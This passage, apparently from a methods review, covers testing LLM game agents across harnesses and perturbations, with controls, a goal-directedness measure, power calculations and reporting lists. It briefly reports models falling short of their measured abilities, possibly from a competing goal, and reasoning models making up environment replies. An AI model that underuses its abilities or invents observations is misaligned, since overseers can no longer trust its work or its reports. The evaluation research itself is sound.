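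Each model played 100 games per version against a perfect opponent. In the harder disguise, GPT-5 nano's share of optimal moves fell from 88.0% to 78.5%, and GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 90.1% to 77.9%. GPT-5 mini's rose from 92.2% to 97.1%. Rada and Lisý conclude that performance is largely unchanged across versions. That is a fair summary of most of the results, but GPT-OSS-120B's 12-point fall would be large in a perturbation test. The researcher should therefore run such changes in every harness and check that the lever has a clearly larger effect.

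Experimenters can also make neutral changes to the harness, which present the same information differently. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) keeps the game fixed and alters one feature of the apparatus at a time. Some of its alterations are neutral, such as listing the actions in the opposite order or writing the history as prose instead of a table. If harnesses A and B have different memory but their results differ no more than those from two such presentations of one harness, memory may not explain the difference.

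Restating the fact and withholding it work best as a pair. Before the main runs, Lencevicius checked that GPT-6 Luna chose correctly in all 160 trial episodes with the fact restated and in only 19 of 160 with it withheld, about what guessing would produce. In the lever game, the agent might pull the lever without an announcement because it has already tried the key or because the lever looks important. If it does so in 30% of runs, a lever pull after an announcement is weaker evidence that the agent used the announcement.

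Testing random and scripted players shows how much of the result requires a language model. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames*, entered three such players in their board games and measured the share of opponents each outranked. The random player averaged 0.8%, a player that followed simple rules 10.0%, and a tree-search program 44.6%. The search program scored 83.3% in Brass: Birmingham, higher than 11 of the 12 language-model agents, and 0% in Wingspan, though it played only six matches of each game, in a separate set of matches. A good score in Brass is therefore weak evidence of an ability specific to language models.

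It helps to test the lever game's sorting rules on two programs, one that always fetches the key and one that always goes for the lever. If the rules mislabel either program, they need fixing before anyone applies them to a model.

When researchers remove components one at a time, the effect attributed to each one can depend on the order of removal, as the ARC-AGI-3 memory experiment illustrates. With only two components, researchers can avoid this problem by testing all four combinations.

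Equal budgets are hard to arrange because two agents that take the same number of steps can use very different numbers of tokens. In *AgenticSTS*, Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built an agent for the card game Slay the Spire 2 that composes a fresh prompt for each decision. The part of the prompt that varies had a median length of about 5,000 tokens. Another team's agent resends its growing history, and its prompt grew from about 9,000 tokens to as many as 500,000 within a run. Under the same limit on total tokens, the second agent's games would end far sooner, while the same limit on steps would let it read far more. Researchers could choose one budget for the main result, set generous limits on the others, and report success at several points before the chosen budget runs out.

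### Comparing what a model did with what it could do

Even with these controls, an agent may fail because it lacks an ability or because it does not fully use one it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, developed a way to tell these causes apart. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They measure how well the model performs each part of a task separately, predict how well it would do on the whole task if it used those abilities fully, and compare that prediction with its actual performance.

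Let $R_\pi$ be the return, or total reward, of an agent with policy $\pi$, and let $\pi_0$ be a policy that acts at random. Let $\Pi_c$ be the set of policies with the agent's measured level of capability, $c$. Then

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_c}\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi'}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}.$$

A score of 1 means that the agent did as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. For example, random play might build a 15 cm tower on average, while the model could build an 18 cm tower if it used its abilities fully. If the model actually builds a 17 cm tower, it scores 2/3. A weak model can score 1 on a task it does badly if it uses its abilities fully.

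The tasks involved three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high.

| Task | What the model had to do | Abilities measured separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the highest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements | Estimating the height of one block |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers of similar height | Listing, evaluating and choosing arrangements |
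| Plan and execute | Do the same, but also build the towers | The same, plus building a specified arrangement |
| Combined | Measure the blocks, then plan and build the two towers | All of the above |

In Everitt and colleagues' information-gathering task, the model could measure a block's height as often as it liked, with a standard error of 10% of that height per measurement. To simulate full use of the model's ability, they took the true heights, added errors like those the model had made when estimating one block, and picked the two blocks that then looked highest, repeating this 10,000 times. In the plan-and-execute task, each action had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and each status update had a 20% chance of including a distracting Wikipedia passage.

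The study tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, with 30 runs per task at each number of blocks. Most models did not fully use their abilities. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest, but even they seemed to fall a little short on the information-gathering and combined tasks, though the uncertainty was too large to be sure.

The main reason was that models did not measure enough. Every model took fewer measurements per block when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably take more measurements, but then built a suboptimal tower without taking them.

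Goal-directedness also differed from performance. No model performed perfectly on the plan-and-execute task, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored very high on goal-directedness because they built about as well as their separate test results predicted. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored lower because they were nearly perfect at building when it was the only task, yet did no better than the other models on the larger task.

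To check whether a longer context caused the shortfall, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation, so that the context was at least as long as in the whole task. With the partial exception of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the models generally did better this way than when they managed the whole task themselves, so context length does not fully explain the shortfall.

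The experimenters tested motivational prompts by adding a line to Gemini 2.0 Flash's system prompt that either told it to "really go for it" or said its answer didn't matter. In the information-gathering task, encouragement improved performance and discouragement reduced it, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model performed far below the level its measured ability predicted. Because the comparison covers one model and one task, it is only modest evidence of how sensitive models in general are to such prompts.

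The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and Everitt and colleagues suggest that goal-directedness is an intrinsic property of a model. That may be right, but they tested the models only in a simple harness with no added scaffolding, so the results don't show whether the order would hold in other harnesses. The study left out models that reason privately because they often made up the environment's replies. It also excluded runs that took too many steps, and because these came mostly from smaller models, excluding them may have raised those models' scores. The measure covers only the goal in the prompt, so a low score could mean laziness, a competing goal such as finishing quickly, or a failure to see how the parts of the task fit together.

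A perturbation test can borrow the method if the researcher measures the abilities inside each harness. In the lever game, the researcher could copy a run just before the agent sets off and ask which object opens the door. A separate test would check whether the agent can reach and use an object that the prompt names. Suppose the agent names the lever 47% of the time in harness A and 99% in harness B, and can use a named object 96% of the time in both. Full use of what it knows would then produce success rates of about 45% and 95%. If random play succeeds 5% of the time, the scores are

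$$\mathrm{GD}_A=\frac{40-5}{45-5}\approx0.88,\qquad \mathrm{GD}_B=\frac{85-5}{95-5}\approx0.89.$$

The agent used what it knew almost equally well in both harnesses, so the 45-point gap in success after the change comes mostly from a difference in what it knew. If it had named the lever almost every time in harness A, as it did in the other harness, its score in A would have been about 0.4, and it would be much more plausible that the agent was pursuing another goal. The measure is unreliable when full use of the agent's abilities would hardly beat random play, because a small error in either rate can then change the score greatly.

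### How many runs

Game experiments often have too few runs to support the comparisons people want to make. *AgenticSTS* has this problem even though its design is otherwise careful. The prompt for each decision has up to five layers, including the rules of the game, summaries of earlier games and a library of strategic advice. Cheng and colleagues could switch off some layers without altering the rest, and they decided in advance to count only the first ten games completed under each condition.

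Gemini 3.1 Pro won 3 of 10 games with the barest prompt (95% confidence interval 11% to 60%) and 6 of 10 with the strategic advice (31% to 83%). Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.37, so a difference at least this large would occur in more than a third of such experiments if the choice of prompt had no effect. The barest prompt was also simpler in other respects. With the fuller prompt but no advice, the model won 4 of 10, so the advice itself accounts for a difference of only two wins.

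Cheng and colleagues describe the result as directional but not statistically significant. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* likewise treats these ten-run conditions as suitable only for exploratory comparisons. However, ten runs per condition is not unusually low, since Cheng and colleagues cite earlier game studies that used 3 to 25.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment needs about

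$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

runs in each arm. For 30% and 60%, this is $7.84\times0.45/0.09\approx39$, so roughly 40 runs per arm, or nearer 50 with Fisher's test. With ten per arm, the same formula gives less than a 30% chance of detecting the difference.

Estimating an interaction takes more runs than estimating a simple difference because it combines four uncertain rates. Suppose success falls from 60% to 30% in one harness and stays at 60% in the other. The interaction is 30 points, the same size as the difference above, but the four terms in the bracket add up to 0.93, so the experiment needs about 81 runs in each of four combinations. That is 324 in total, compared with about 80 for the simple comparison. An interaction of 15 points would need roughly 340 runs per combination.

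The 43-point contrast in the invented example is easier to detect. With 100 runs per combination, its 95% confidence interval is about 29 to 57 points. With ten, the interval would be about -2 to 88 points, so the researcher could not rule out that the harness made no difference.

These calculations assume independent runs. Two runs on the same level tend to have similar results, so 100 runs on 50 levels may contain less information than 100 runs on 100 levels. The analysis should therefore treat the level as the unit, for example by resampling whole levels to calculate a confidence interval. Using the same levels in every combination usually helps, because differences in their difficulty largely cancel out.

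Small text games make large samples affordable. The 9,680 episodes that GPT-6 Luna played for Lencevicius cost about $74. But a budget limit cut the planned number of templates from 290 to 200, which left an estimated 65% chance of detecting the smallest effect of interest in the main test. The actual effect was so large that the smaller sample did not matter.

Comparisons between models can be even weaker. Cheng and colleagues gave two other models the stored summaries and advice from Gemini's games. Qwen 3.6 27B's average score rose from 14.6 to 26.9, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 41.3 to 33.8. But each average comes from only five games, and neither model won any of them.

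### Choosing harnesses before the results

A researcher who tries many harnesses and reports the pair that differs most will often find a false interaction between perturbation and harness. Six harnesses make 15 pairs. If the perturbation had the same effect in all six, and the researcher tested every pair at the 5% level, at least one pair would appear to differ about 37% of the time.

The same problem arises with several models or games. In one part of the board-game study, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-Max did better in Qwen Code than in OpenCode in all six matched Splendor scenarios. A simple test gives a p-value of 0.031, which rises to 0.125 after correction for the four combinations of model and game in that part of the study. The researchers treat the result as a reason to repeat the experiment.

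Researchers should choose the harnesses, the main contrast, the sorting rules and the number of runs in advance. A sensible set of harnesses is a plain one, the developer's own, and a version of either one with only the component under study changed. Researchers should also report any harnesses they tried in pilot runs.

A written plan makes later choices visible, even though it does not prevent all of them. Lencevicius registered two competing predictions about how much retained reasoning contributes on ARC-AGI-3. Under the original rules, neither prediction held. After an amendment replaced one run, the results matched the prediction that retained reasoning supplies at least half of the gain. The paper reports both outcomes, which readers need in order to judge the amended result properly.

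### Studies that come close

Very few studies test a game perturbation under different harness designs, and none appears to have also classified what the agents were pursuing after the game changed. Several studies do part of this.

Among game studies, *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) probably comes closest to separating model from harness. Its agent, XENON, records which items are needed to make others and corrects the record from experience by fixed procedures, without relying on the language model to correct itself. The paper compares XENON with earlier agents, including in versions of Minecraft with altered rules, and reports that XENON was unusually robust. One measure counts the items whose requirements the agent has recorded correctly, which directly tests its knowledge of the rules. But the agents differ in several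 components at once, and none of the measures concerns a change of goal.

*CRAFT* provides a clearer example of an interaction between harness and perturbation, though with robots. One of its memory designs kept using records made under an old rule after the rule had changed without warning. Adding a procedure to detect outdated records raised the agent's average utility after a change by a small amount, 0.027, with an interval from 0.015 to 0.040. When the rule stayed the same, the procedure never activated and made no difference.

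Lencevicius's lookup experiment measured an interaction more precisely than any of these studies, but it did not include a rule change. *EvoArena* tests agents on successive versions of a task and compares their success with and without a memory that tracks changes.

Other work varies the models and perturbations but not the harness. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) tested five models in a grid game with hidden rules, noisy observations and changing conditions. Different models did best under different conditions, and a weaker model sometimes beat a stronger one. Repeating the test in a second harness would show whether those reversals are due to the models rather than the harness.

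### What to report

A report of a crossed perturbation test should include:

- the exact model versions, reasoning settings and dates of the runs
- every harness the researcher tried, with its prompts and memory settings, and the reason for choosing the ones in the main test
- both versions of the game, and the text the model received when it made the decisive choice
- the number of levels and of runs per level in each combination, and whether the levels were the same throughout
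- the success rate in every combination, and the interaction contrast with its confidence interval
- the number of failures of each kind, the sorting rules, and how often the two people who sorted them agreed
- the result of each control in each harness
- the limits on steps, tokens and time, and how many runs reached them
- every change to the plan, with its date and whether the researcher had already seen results
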